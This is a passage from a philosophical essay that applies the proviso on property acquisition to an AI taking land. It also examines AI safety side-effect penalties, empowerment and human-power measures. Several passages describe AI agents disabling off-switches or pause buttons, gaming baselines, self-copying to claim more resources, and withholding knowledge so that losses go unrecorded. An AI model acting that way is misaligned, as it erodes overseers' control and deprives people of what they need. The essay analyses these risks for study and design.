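Suppose A and B each used to get 50 bushels of wheat from the common land. A takes the land and reorganises the farming, which now produces 130 bushels. A keeps 75 and pays B 55. B is five bushels better off than on the common land, so A's title satisfies Nozick's proviso. But if B is an equally good organiser, B could have taken the land, kept 75 and paid A 55. A therefore gets 20 bushels more than B simply for being first. Cohen adds that B may have held back out of consideration for A.

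Nozick's proviso lets A keep B off the land even if B is the better organiser and both might have had more wheat had B taken it. If only B can organise, A can take the land, tell B to design the new system, pay B the same 55 bushels, and profit from B's improvement.

Bea would have got 90 units by enclosing the valley first, so on this comparison the AI owes her another 50. This figure of 90 is based on her farming the valley with her neighbours. If she could have leased it to the AI, which gets 1,000 units out of it, she might have asked for several hundred. So the baseline depends on what we imagine her doing with the land.

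Cohen also questions whether the land was initially free for anyone to take. The residents may have owned it jointly, as two people may own a house. One of them can't wall off a third of the house against the other's will, even if what is left is worth more than the other's share was before. The AI would likewise need Bea's consent, however generous its offer. She could refuse even an enclosure that would benefit her, so the AI would have to pay whatever price she could negotiate.

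Cohen thinks joint ownership conflicts with self-ownership, since people can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, and they would need permission to use any of it. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* argues against him that joint ownership always makes self-ownership merely formal, whereas private property does so only in his unusual example, in which one of two people owns everything. But a valley with one AI owner looks a lot like that example.

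The main problem with counting what others might have done is that everyone can make the same claim. If each of the ten residents would have got 120 units by enclosing the valley first, the AI would owe them 1,200 in total, but the valley yields only 1,000. Cohen accepts this sort of result. He says that under any economic system, someone would have done better under some alternative that we can't reasonably ignore. A proviso strong enough to be defensible would therefore condemn almost every system, so he concludes that we should stop testing economic systems this way.

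One replacement he considers is John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off people under one system with the worst-off people under another, whoever they are. A society can meet that standard and still leave Bea with less than she would have had under a different system, as long as someone else under that system would have been at least as badly off as she is now.

### An equal share

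Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources. Cohen explains the appeal of this combination, although he thinks it cannot deliver the equality that socialists want. I have some special claim to decide what my arm does because it is mine, but nobody has a comparable tie to any piece of raw land. Anyone who takes land should therefore leave others able to take an equal share.

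According to Spafford, Hillel Steiner calls shares equal when they have the same market value, while Michael Otsuka calls them equal when they give their owners equal opportunity for well-being. On Steiner's measure, each of the ten claimants should have 100 of the 1,000 units, so Bea is 60 short. On Otsuka's measure, she is also 60 short if everyone has the same needs. But if a disability means she needs twice as much as each of her neighbours for the same opportunity, she should have two elevenths of the total, or about 182 units, and is about 142 short.

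Both calculations treat the whole 1,000 as the value of the land, which favors Bea. If people own themselves, they have a strong claim to what their work adds, and the AI or its owner will likewise claim what its machines add. Suppose the machines account for 700 of the 1,000 units. That leaves 300 to divide, so the equal share is 30 and the enclosure passes. The verdict changes when the land's contribution falls below 400. Separating the two contributions is hard, and the AI will probably know more about them than anyone else in the valley.

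Equal shares also raise the problem of who is entitled to one. Luper (1999), in *Natural Resources, Gadgets and Artificial Life*, imagines twelve people who each take a twelfth of the world's resources, so that none of them can complain. Between them they raise twenty-four children, but they leave everything to six of them. The other eighteen get nothing, although they have no weaker claim to the earth than the original twelve. Luper concludes that any policy on natural resources must treat all generations equitably.

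### What Bea can still do

The AI could deliver Bea's 40 units every year to a flat overlooking the valley and never let her through the gate. Every baseline so far that is measured in units would give the same verdict as if she were still farming there. Cohen finds it odd that people who prize running one's own life pay so little attention to what someone loses by coming under another's command.

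Eric Mack's proviso is meant to measure something closer to this. He introduced it in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), deriving it from a richer idea of self-ownership. As Rodgers (2021) summarises it in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, nobody may severely disable other people's "world-interactive powers", and this applies to takings, uses of property, and whole systems of property. Roughly, Bea's talents and energies are abilities to do things with the world around her, so owning her hands is not much use if she may touch nothing. Mack (2010), in *The Natural Right of Property*, adds that people have an original right not to be precluded from making outside things their own.

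The figure of 40 units isn't enough to decide whether the enclosure passes this proviso. It probably passes if Bea can rent a workshop in the next town, take a job there or buy a small plot. If the AI owns everything within reach and offers her only deliveries, the enclosure probably fails, even if the deliveries came to 400 units. More money would help her only if there were somebody to buy access from. Otherwise she would need to be given land, tools or a place to work.

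According to *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique with nearly the same title as Mack's paper, Edward Feser accepts Mack's limit on how owners use their property, even though he had argued that taking an unowned thing wrongs nobody. The critique denies that self-ownership can ground such a limit. *On Mack on Locke on Property* similarly argues that people could own themselves fully while natural resources stayed in the commons forever and nobody had any power to appropriate them.

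Much of this dispute depends on where the self ends. If it ends at the skin, Bea still has everything she owns, whatever happens to the valley. Daniel Russell observes that some libertarians extend it further, so that owning yourself includes some control over things outside your body. This is much like the argument about how wide to draw a person's membrane.

Mack's proviso also needs a baseline, although it is less obvious than in the others. Mack warns against judging whether someone has disabled a person's powers by looking at concrete features of the natural world. Rodgers thinks Mack can't avoid this as much as he suggests, and Bea's case supports Rodgers. Suppose she is a potter. If the valley never had any clay, the AI didn't stop her from making pots when it enclosed the land, but if the valley had a good clay pit, the AI may have. We can't tell these cases apart without knowing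 what the valley offered when it was open.

Bas van der Vossen, whose proposal Spafford discusses at length, asks instead whether Bea's ability to acquire property depends on someone else's choices. It does if the AI is the only employer and landlord. Van der Vossen thinks people could take all the land without making latecomers dependent in this way, as long as enough employers competed for the latecomers' work.

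Spafford replies that the dependence moves elsewhere. Suppose X and Y are about to take all the land between them, and Z will arrive later. If X would refuse to hire Z, Z would depend entirely on Y, and Y's taking would break the rule. So whether Y may take land depends on X's willingness to hire, which makes Y subject to X. Adding more employers only moves the problem to another of them. Spafford concludes that early takers must leave some land for latecomers, and probably equal shares. But the argument counts Y as subject to X because of a choice X is quite unlikely to make, which may not worry someone who cares about real dependence.

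Widerquist would care a great deal whether the AI pays Bea her 40 units unconditionally or only if she works for the AI, because he thinks freedom requires the effective power to refuse to cooperate with other people. An unconditional 40 would give her that power, since it covers her basic needs, but a wage of 40 would not if she had no other way to live.

The results so far are:

| What sets the standard for Bea | What she must have | Verdict on 40 units | Cure |
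|---|---|---|---|
| A world without property | 10 | Passes | None needed |
| A decent minimum | 30 | Passes if her income is secure | None needed |
| The world without the AI | 60 | Fails | 20 a year, with a guarantee against harmful waiving |
| The world without the AI, if the AI gains by worsening her position | 60 | Probably fails | 20 a year |
| Her own enclosure of the valley | 90 | Fails | 50 a year |
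| Joint ownership | Whatever she agrees to | Fails without her consent | Her consent |
| An equal share by market value | 100 | Fails | 60 a year |
| Equal opportunity for well-being | 100 if her needs are average | Fails | 60 a year |
| Her power to act in the world | No fixed amount | Depends on what she can still reach and use | Access to land, tools or work |

### When the taker can copy itself

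A low baseline is less dangerous when owners need workers, because competition for workers can keep wages well above it. An AI that needs no workers has no such reason to pay Bea 40 units. It could pay her 11 and still pass Nozick's test. According to Cohen, Nozick would say that people whose labour nobody wants to buy may die, but that they would have died in the state of nature anyway. If the AI does all the work in the valley, that answer applies to every resident.

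The low baselines also don't rise when the valley becomes more productive. Suppose the AI learns to get 10,000 units a year from the same land. An equal share rises to 1,000 units, if we credit the gain to the land. A forager still gets 10, the decent minimum is still 30, and Bea would still have 60 if the AI had never existed. The AI can keep the entire gain under those three tests.

Spafford's baseline has a different weakness, because AI systems are easy to replace. If this AI had not existed, the company that runs it might have installed another one, which would have enclosed the valley and paid Bea 35 units. Compared with that world, she is 5 units better off, so the enclosure satisfies the proviso. The same defense could be made for every copy of a system, since another copy would have done the same. To get the baseline back to 60, we have to remove all the interchangeable systems from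 the comparison at once, and somebody has to decide which systems count as interchangeable.

The equal-shares baseline, which looked the most favourable to Bea, is also the one that copying affects most. If the AI counts as a claimant, there are eleven claimants and each is due about 91 units. If it then makes 14 copies of itself, there are 25 claimants, the equal share is 40, and Bea has no complaint. After 89 copies there are 100 claimants, the equal share is 10, and the enclosure passes with 30 units to spare. The AIs are then entitled to 900 units between them, although nobody has crossed a boundary or moved a fence. To apply Otsuka's measure, we would first need to know whether the copies have any well-being, and then how many units each needs for an equal opportunity for well-being.

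The simplest way to prevent this is to say that AIs have no claim of their own. The ten residents then keep their 100 units each, however many systems a company runs. That rule would be hard to defend if some AIs turned out to have interests that matter in the way Bea's do. Another way is to fix the list of claimants on the day of the enclosure, but that would also exclude children born later, who would be in the same position as the eighteen in Luper's example.

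A third option is to give an AI and all its copies one share to divide. Bea would then be due 91 units however often the AI copied itself. But if the same rule applied to people, Bea's ten children would have to divide her share while her neighbour's only child inherited a whole one. Anyone who wants to apply the rule only to AIs has to explain why making a copy differs from having a child. One difference is that an AI could make copies purely to claim more land.

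Luper offers a principle that doesn't need this distinction. Each generation may consume resources and reproduce at given rates only if it can reasonably expect every later generation to be able to do the same. Suppose each AI needs 5 units a year to run, so the valley can support 200 of them if the people get nothing. If a single AI doubles its numbers every month, there will be 128 after seven months, and after eight there would be 256, more than the valley can support. The first AI can foresee this, so Luper's principle forbids even the first doubling at that rate. The principle would also limit Bea's descendants, but people reproduce more slowly, so they would have much longer to adjust.

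## Writing the limit as a rule for a machine

An AI can follow limits like these only if someone turns them into conditions that a program can check. The proviso translates fairly directly into a constraint:

> An act a is permissible only if Mᵢ(a) ≥ Mᵢ(b) for every person i

Here Mᵢ is a measure of person i's situation, a is the act the AI is considering, and b is the baseline. Compensation counts on the left side of the inequality, so an AI that fences a field can still satisfy the constraint by making up the loss. When results are uncertain, it would be safer to require the inequality to hold with, say, 99% probability than to compare averages, because averages could allow the AI to take a 50% chance of leaving the villager without dinner if the other outcome were good enough.

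Nearly everything depends on M and b. If M counts the outcomes the villager can bring about, fencing one field takes her from five to four, and the constraint forbids it. Applied to her neighbour, it would also forbid him from getting up early and picking a field clean. A milder version adds a floor, F:

> Mᵢ(a) ≥ the smaller of Mᵢ(b) and F

With F set at three outcomes, the AI may fence two of the four fields but not a third. If someone starts with only two outcomes, the AI may not take either. This rule is close to what "enough" means in Locke's clause, but somebody still has to choose F.

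### Penalties for closing off the future

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers arrived at similar formulas while working on a different problem. They wanted a robot that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking the vases in its way, without anyone having to list the vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward at each step:

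> reward for the task − β · d(s ; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′ in some respect, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because a robot that must always be able to restore the starting state could never break eggs to make an omelette. This is a good objection to constraints on the state of the world. It is weaker against the proviso, which constrains what happens to people, because breaking eggs for an omelette doesn't make the person who ordered it worse off.

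Unlike a constraint, a penalty also has the drawback that a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the AI loses 4 points for closing the villager's last field and gains 10 from the fuel crop, it will close the field.

For d, Krakovna and her colleagues propose relative reachability:

> d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over all states x of max( R(s′ ; x) − R(s ; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of possible states. R(s ; x) is how easily the AI can get the world from state s to state x. It is 1 if the world is already in x and 0 if there is no way to get there. Otherwise, it shrinks by a discount factor for every step of the best route. The "max" means that only losses count. Earlier methods asked only whether the AI could get back to the baseline state, so they penalised it equally for breaking one vase or a hundred. Averaging over all states makes the larger loss cost more.

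An AI that burns the village's wood can no longer reach any state in which those trees are standing, so it receives a substantial penalty. But if it fences a field and keeps the key to the gate, it can still reach the state with the gate open. If reopening the gate takes two steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the reachability of that state falls only from 1 to 0.98, and without discounting it doesn't fall at all. Relative reachability therefore detects destruction much better than exclusion, because R measures which states the AI can reach, not which states the villager can reach.

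Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a collection of side goals, which may be random:

> penalty = Σ over side goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the AI could expect on side goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The rule divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the AI's reward.

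Suppose the AI has two side goals, growing beans and running computers, and could get 10 points on each if it did nothing. After it fences a field and plants a fuel crop, it could get 9 on beans and 14 on computing. The penalty is 1 + 4 = 5, or 0.25 after dividing by 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, fencing reduces the AI's reward by about 0.17 points.

Most of that penalty comes from the AI's gain in computing, not from the lost beans. Turner and colleagues count gains deliberately. If only losses counted, an AI could avoid a shutdown without penalty, because staying on would leave it better able to pursue every side goal. Counting gains also discourages an AI from taking things that make it more powerful, which protects the villager indirectly. But the penalty doesn't measure her ability to feed herself. If the AI ruined something that only she could use, its ability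 to pursue its side goals wouldn't change, so the penalty would be zero.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a pacing human, or disabling an off-switch. An agent gained 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, although it never observed the loss. Five randomly generated side goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The basic version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead, and the shutdown came later.

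The penalty λ was also hard to set. With λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and put every side goal out of reach, which incurred a penalty of λ for a reward of 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent successor, adjusts λ while the AI is running to control how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. It also lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring function, which could in principle include the villager's situation. But its guarantee concerns the overall rate of bad outcomes, and even at a rate of 1%, the same villager could suffer all of them. The proviso applies to each person separately.

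In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and other researchers derived a similar penalty from the idea that somebody may later give the AI a different task. The AI earns extra reward for keeping such tasks possible:

> extra reward = β · Σ over tasks i of F(i) · min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) )

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the AI could do it from state s. This form applies to a world without chance events. Taking the smaller of the two values gives the AI no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway, so it has no reason to stop other people from using things up. But the tasks are still the AI's own. If the next one might be to pick beans in a field the AI has fenced, the AI can unlock the gate and pick them, so the fence barely lowers its score.

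### Choosing the comparison state

The researchers' baselines resemble the philosophers'. The simplest is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began work. Varden (2010) reports in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge* that the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that the only relevant baseline is "the condition of others prior to the appropriation".

Krakovna and colleagues show what can go wrong when the starting state is used as the baseline, in a grid world modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches him, even though this doesn't help with its task. In the village, such an AI would have a reason to stop the neighbour from felling a tree to build a house.

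The proviso depends on people's situations, so it would not forbid the neighbour's house or the customer's meal. But it is hard to apply to losses the AI didn't cause. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider requiring that people's long-term power, added up as described below, never fall below its starting value. They warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. In a severe drought, for example, every available act might leave the villagers below their starting point, and the constraint would then forbid every act, including doing nothing.

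The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing, which is close to Spafford's world without the taker. It has two versions. Krakovna and colleagues use one in which the AI is on but idle, and they attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein another in which nobody ever switches the AI on. Spafford rejected the idle version because an idle AI's robots can still block a gateway.

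With this baseline, an agent can have a reason to undo the good it has done. In another of the grid worlds, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The AI that cured a potato blight and later took the gains back raised a similar problem, which Spafford addressed by keeping earlier benefits in the comparison. The simple proviso, written as a constraint, would give that AI no reason to bring the blight back but would still allow it to.

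The inaction baseline, like Spafford's, excuses a grab that somebody else would have made. If another company's machine would have burned the wood a day later, the AI that burns it today deprives the villager of only one day's use of it.

To stop the agent from putting the vase back, both groups of researchers use the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything that has happened so far. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures on a simple learning agent. The starting-state baseline led the agent to interfere with the sushi, and the inaction baseline led it to put the vase back whenever lifting the vase off had carried a penalty. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided these problems and were sensitive to the size of the damage.

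But the stepwise baseline suits the proviso badly in some ways. Nozick thought that the owner of a water hole must share it if all the others dry up. Under stepwise inaction, a fence around the water hole becomes part of the baseline one step after it goes up. An AI that keeps the gate locked during the drought is then doing nothing, as the baseline assumes, so it owes nobody anything.

It also makes any tolerance for small losses dangerous. A designer might let each act worsen a person's situation by up to 1%, since almost any act leaves somebody slightly worse off. After a hundred losses of 1%, Bea's 60 units would be down to about 22, although each act met the standard.

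The rule also has to account for delayed harm. The valley's wells ran dry years after the AI started pumping, and by then the low water was already part of the stepwise baseline. The remedy is to simulate two futures from each step, one in which the AI acts and then stops, and one in which it doesn't act. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later point, which was nine steps ahead in their experiments. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over the whole future but give later ones less weight. At a discount factor of 0.996 a day, a permanent loss of water that begins in three years gets about 1.2% of the weight of one that begins today.

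The philosophers' baselines handle these cases better but are harder to compute. After thirty years in the valley, an AI using Spafford's baseline would have to estimate how the town would have developed without it, while still crediting itself for the blight it cured. That estimate becomes less certain each year. The stepwise baseline requires the AI to predict only what would happen if it paused now, and it can sometimes check that prediction by pausing.

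### Counting what people can do

Empowerment can measure the villager's own options. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005, an agent's empowerment is the most information its actions can carry about what happens next:

> E(s) = max over p of I(A ; S′)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and p is the probability that the agent chooses each action. I(A ; S′) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S′. If every action reliably leads to a different result, E is the logarithm of the number of results.

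The villager can stay at home or go to any open field, so her empowerment is log₂(open fields + 1). It is 2.32 bits with four fields open, 2 with three, 1.58 with two, 1 with one and 0 with none. Closing the first field lowers her empowerment by about a third of a bit and closing the last lowers it by a whole bit, which seems roughly right. A floor of 2 bits would let the AI fence one field.

It matters whose empowerment a designer measures. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier proposal from Amodei and other researchers to avoid side effects by minimising the AI's own empowerment. That would limit how powerful the AI gets but would not measure how much the AI leaves the villager.

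Measuring her empowerment can also produce odd results. If the AI fenced every field but let her choose one of five parcels each morning, her empowerment would return to 2.32 bits, even though she would rely on the AI for everything she ate.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used a form of empowerment to study an AI that helps one person while somebody else is nearby. They measure the bystander's loss as

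> D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later moments counting for less. They calculate it from how the bystander actually behaves and not from the best possible choice of p. This makes D the nearest thing in these experiments to a proviso for third parties, since it compares one person's options with what they would have been under a different AI policy.

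They generated 400 layouts of a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. In each, a simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goals that moved when they reached them. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. This table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the reference assistant, which acted at random:

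| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Freezing somebody would probably count as crossing a boundary. The assistants in the other three rows could not freeze anyone, and they still disempowered the bystander in 31% to 61% of layouts. One layout shows resource preemption, where the resource is the bystander's goal square. The assistant pushed boxes toward the goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the square for the rest of the episode.

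Yang and colleagues also explain why a measure of reachable states can miss this kind of loss. Suppose the AI opens one randomly chosen field gate each day, and the villager can eat only there. She still visits every field over time, so every state remains reachable. But her decisions no longer affect where she goes, so her actions carry no information about the result.

The percentages depend heavily on the reference assistant. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box alone because moving it never helped the user, whereas the reference assistant, acting at random, would sometimes have moved it, so failing to free the bystander counted as disempowerment. Compared with a grid that had no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. The simulated people also never adapted to being blocked, and the measure covered only the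 next three moves.

In a smaller experiment with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. In 52% of those 106, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. A constraint might hinder the user less than the sum did, because the assistant would only have to avoid reducing the bystander's options, not keep increasing them.

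### Adding up power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should actively increase what people can do. They measure one person's power in state s by the goals she can attain:

> W(s) = log₂ Σ over goals g of V(s, g)^ζ

V(s, g) is the probability that she brings about g if she wants to, given how the AI will behave and how well she makes decisions. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. If she can attain k different goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment. With four dependable fields and her home, the villager has 2.32 bits again. If each field feeds her only 70% of the time, the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, and she has 1.57 bits.

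The AI does not need to know which goal she actually has, which avoids one of the difficulties that led Critch to prefer boundaries to preferences. But it does need a model of how she behaves, and that can produce a nasty result. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI choosing how many options to give an imperfect decision-maker will offer about

> k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. They present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But suppose the AI puts the villager's β at 1, so that with five outcomes available she gets the one she wants only about 40% of the time. With ζ at 2, the formula gives 1.7. Her measured power is then −0.29 bits with all four fields open and 0.10 bits with only one open. The AI could fence three fields and claim to have increased her power. A constraint that used this measure would let it do so. To prevent this, a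 designer could let the AI recommend options but not remove them, or measure her power as though she chose well.

Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power by giving the AI a score that falls as the sum of 2^(−W) rises, where W is each person's power. For someone with k certain options, 2^(−W) is 1/k, so losing an option lowers the score most when a person has few. They chose this form partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. If one person goes from two options to one, no gain to one other person who already has at least two can make up for it.

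But gains to two other people can outweigh the villager's loss. Suppose the villager and two neighbours each have two outcomes, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. The AI closes the villager's last field and uses it in a way that gives each neighbour five outcomes. The sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which is an improvement by the AI's standard, even though the villager can now only stay at home.

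A parameter ξ controls how strongly the score protects the people with the fewest options. Each person contributes 2^(−ξW), and the sums above use ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025. Their 2026 paper leaves ξ open and shows that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k others who started with two options each can make up for taking someone's last choice. Protecting one villager from the combined gains of a thousand people requires a ξ of about 10, and protecting her from those of eight billion requires about 33. At that point the score gives almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options. The constraint for each person protects her without ξ, but it may also stop the AI from doing great good for thousands when one person would lose a little.

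The two approaches also differ in how much they require of the AI. An AI under the proviso is allowed to leave the village's marsh undrained, whereas one that maximises people's power has a reason to drain it and give the villagers a fifth field. It also has a reason to protect itself, since people lose its help if it stops working. Heitzig and Potham find that such an AI will probably disable a button that destroys it, and might disable a pause button if it thinks people depend heavily on its help.

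They tested the idea in one small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated human and the place she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told what she wanted. This is encouraging, but the robot had no use for anything she needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about preemption. In their analysis of scarce resources, the robot usually splits a fixed amount equally between two people. They don't ask how much it would keep for itself, and they admit that it might gain more power than the people it helps.

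Their promising answer to the parcels is for a designer to make the AI plan as though it had a small chance of starting to act at random, or even of trying to reduce people's power. Parcels would then be worth less than an open field, because the villager could still gather beans there if the AI turned against her. Any measure used in the constraint could include the same assumption.

### What only the AI knows

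Whichever measure a designer picks, the AI has to know what a resource is worth to people, and someone has to decide whose knowledge to use in valuing it. Suppose a hill outside the village contains an ore that only the AI knows how to use. The villagers consider the hill worthless, so by their estimate the AI can take it without making anyone worse off. But the AI estimates that the hill is worth 400 units a year, and on that figure the villagers may lose a great deal.

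Varden argues that Locke and his modern followers implicitly assume that everyone applying the proviso has the latest scientific knowledge. Before people knew about iron, they had no reason to treat a mountain full of ore differently from any other mountain, and the discovery changed what counted as leaving "as good" for others. But knowledge usually comes from somebody's work. If the proviso requires a scientist to share what she finds, she loses control over the fruits of her labour and has to spend time on ends she didn't choose. Her choice of what to study can also disrupt everyone else's property rights.

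Her example is a geologist who finds oil under a farmer's land. Under the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan's version of the proviso, each person may hold the largest share of land that everybody could have at once, measured by how much welfare the land can produce. The oil makes the farm so valuable that the farmer is now allowed to keep only a small part of it, perhaps too little to farm. The geologist could also choose not to survey her friends' land.

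Varden tries two repairs and finds both inadequate. If each person's share depends on what that person actually knows, people with less knowledge can't check whether anyone's share is fair. If shares depend on what people knew when they first took the land, who gets the valuable parts is a matter of luck, and historians can upset the whole distribution by discovering that someone knew more than we thought. The second repair would also greatly favor an AI, which could keep everything it discovered after the cut-off date.

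Part of her argument applies less to an AI than to a geologist. A developer can order an AI to report what it knows about the hill before taking it, and this wouldn't interfere with a choice of career, as it might for a geologist. The company might still claim the discovery as the product of its own investment. The worry about arbitrary power is stronger for an AI, since one that does most of the surveying can decide which hills anyone finds out about. It could also avoid studying what it leaves behind, or what it plans to take, so that its records never showed a loss.

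The human-power measure makes this problem worse when a designer uses it as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham (2026) stipulate that adding a goal a person can't attain doesn't change her power. The villager doesn't know how to mine the ore, so she can't attain any goal that involves mining it, and losing the hill doesn't reduce her power by this measure. An AI trying to increase her power would have a reason to teach her about the ore, but one that only had to avoid reducing it would do better not to tell her.

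Makovi's objection that nobody can compare different people's satisfaction does not affect the constraint, which, like Nozick's proviso, compares each person only with herself, but it does affect Heitzig and Potham's total. They use probabilities, which can't exceed 1, instead of utilities, which have no upper limit, so that no one person dominates the total. But the designer is still deciding to treat a bit of one person's power as equal to a bit of another's.

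The comparison also becomes necessary again whenever the AI can't satisfy the constraint for everyone. If a dry year leaves enough water for only nine of the ten residents of Bea's valley, somebody has to decide who goes short or how to share the shortage.

Makovi also points out that values are hard to work out without market prices, and this problem is harder to avoid. An AI that offers compensation has to know how many loaves make up for a lost field, and an unowned field has no price. The AI could ask the villager, but she would have a reason to ask for too much, and the AI's owner would have a reason to assume she had. Leaving a field open avoids the calculation, which is a practical argument for a floor of actual land and water rather than payments.

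### Developers' rules on resources

AI companies already give their models written rules about acquiring resources, and these mostly concern what the AI itself acquires and does. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or login credentials. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked its Claude models not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and to use the power they have with restraint.

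One could call these rules of thrift. Roughly, they compare what the AI takes with what its task requires, whereas a proviso compares what other people have left with a baseline. An AI can satisfy either one while violating the other. If a company tells an AI to grow as much fuel as it can, the task requires all four fields. The AI can fence them without pursuing any aim of its own or exceeding its authority, but the villager then has nowhere to gather food. An AI that needs ten buckets of sand and takes eleven from a long beach violates a rule of thrift, but everyone else still has as much sand as they can use.

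Thrift is much easier to check. An auditor needs to know the task and what the AI holds, but doesn't need to simulate a village without the AI or find out what the village's hills are worth. Thrift also restrains an AI from building up power it might misuse later, even if nobody has lost anything yet. But its limit depends on how much the company asks for, and the company can always authorise more.

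Both companies also tell their models to avoid harming other people, which could cover the villager. But to apply that instruction to the fields, a model has to decide whether she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, which also requires a baseline.

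## Many takers and market prices: limits on totals

The rules described so far mostly judge one AI at a time, but companies will run many. If a rule lets each AI take up to 1% of a shared resource, a thousand AIs could take all of it while each took only 0.1%, a tenth of its limit.

Measuring each taking against what is left helps only a little. If each system takes 0.1% of what the previous one left, only 14% remains after two thousand systems, just as a hundred losses of 1% still cost Bea most of her income.

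Comparing the actual world with one in which a particular taker is absent doesn't reveal the loss either. Suppose people need 30% of the resource. If any one of the thousand systems had stayed away, people would have only 0.1%, which is still far too little. If the other systems had split its portion, people would have nothing. Nozick's proviso covers owners who push others below the baseline by acting together, but these systems may be unconnected.

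A designer could set a lower limit for each system. To leave people 30%, a thousand systems may take 0.07% each. But if a company then doubles the number of systems, each must drop to 0.035%, or together they will again take everything. It is simpler to limit the total:

> x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ T − R

Each x is what one taker uses, T is the whole supply, and R is the amount reserved for people. Adding or copying takers doesn't change the right-hand side. In the valley, the limit of 700 cubic metres of groundwater a day would then apply to all the AIs together.

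Somebody then has to count what everyone takes and decide who stops when the total reaches the limit. If each system takes 0.1% and people need 30%, the 701st has to take nothing, even though it would take only as much as each of the first 700 did.

### Bought, not taken

So far the takers have taken resources without paying, but they could also buy them. The lodger in the village owns only a coat and a spoon. She earns $20,000 a year and needs 5,000 units of energy and food, which cost her $10,000 at $2 a unit and her whole income at $4. At any higher price, she has to go without something she needs.

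Now a thousand firms run by AIs start buying from the same fixed supply. Each firm's purchases raise the price by 0.4 cents, which adds $20 a year to the lodger's bill, an amount she would hardly notice. After 500 firms have arrived, the price is $4. After all thousand have arrived, it is $6, and her income buys 3,333 units. Every seller sold willingly, and the firms affected her only through the price, so nobody crossed her boundary.

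Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that other people's trades have on someone only through prices. Factory smoke is different because it dirties the neighbours' washing directly. When economists judge whether a market is efficient, they usually count effects like smoke but not effects through prices. The extra $4 that the lodger pays for each unit goes to the seller, so her loss and the seller's gain cancel out. A higher price also encourages producers to make more and users to waste less. A ban on harming people through prices would forbid most of economic life, since a new bakery takes customers from the old one and anyone who buys a house makes the next one slightly more expensive.

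These are good reasons, but they have limits. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people lack information or cannot insure themselves against important risks, price effects generally stop cancelling out, and a government could in principle make everyone better off by intervening. More supply also takes time to arrive, and for land or sunlight it may never come. The cancelling is also measured in dollars, so the lodger's last loaf counts the same as the seller's hundredth if both have the same price.

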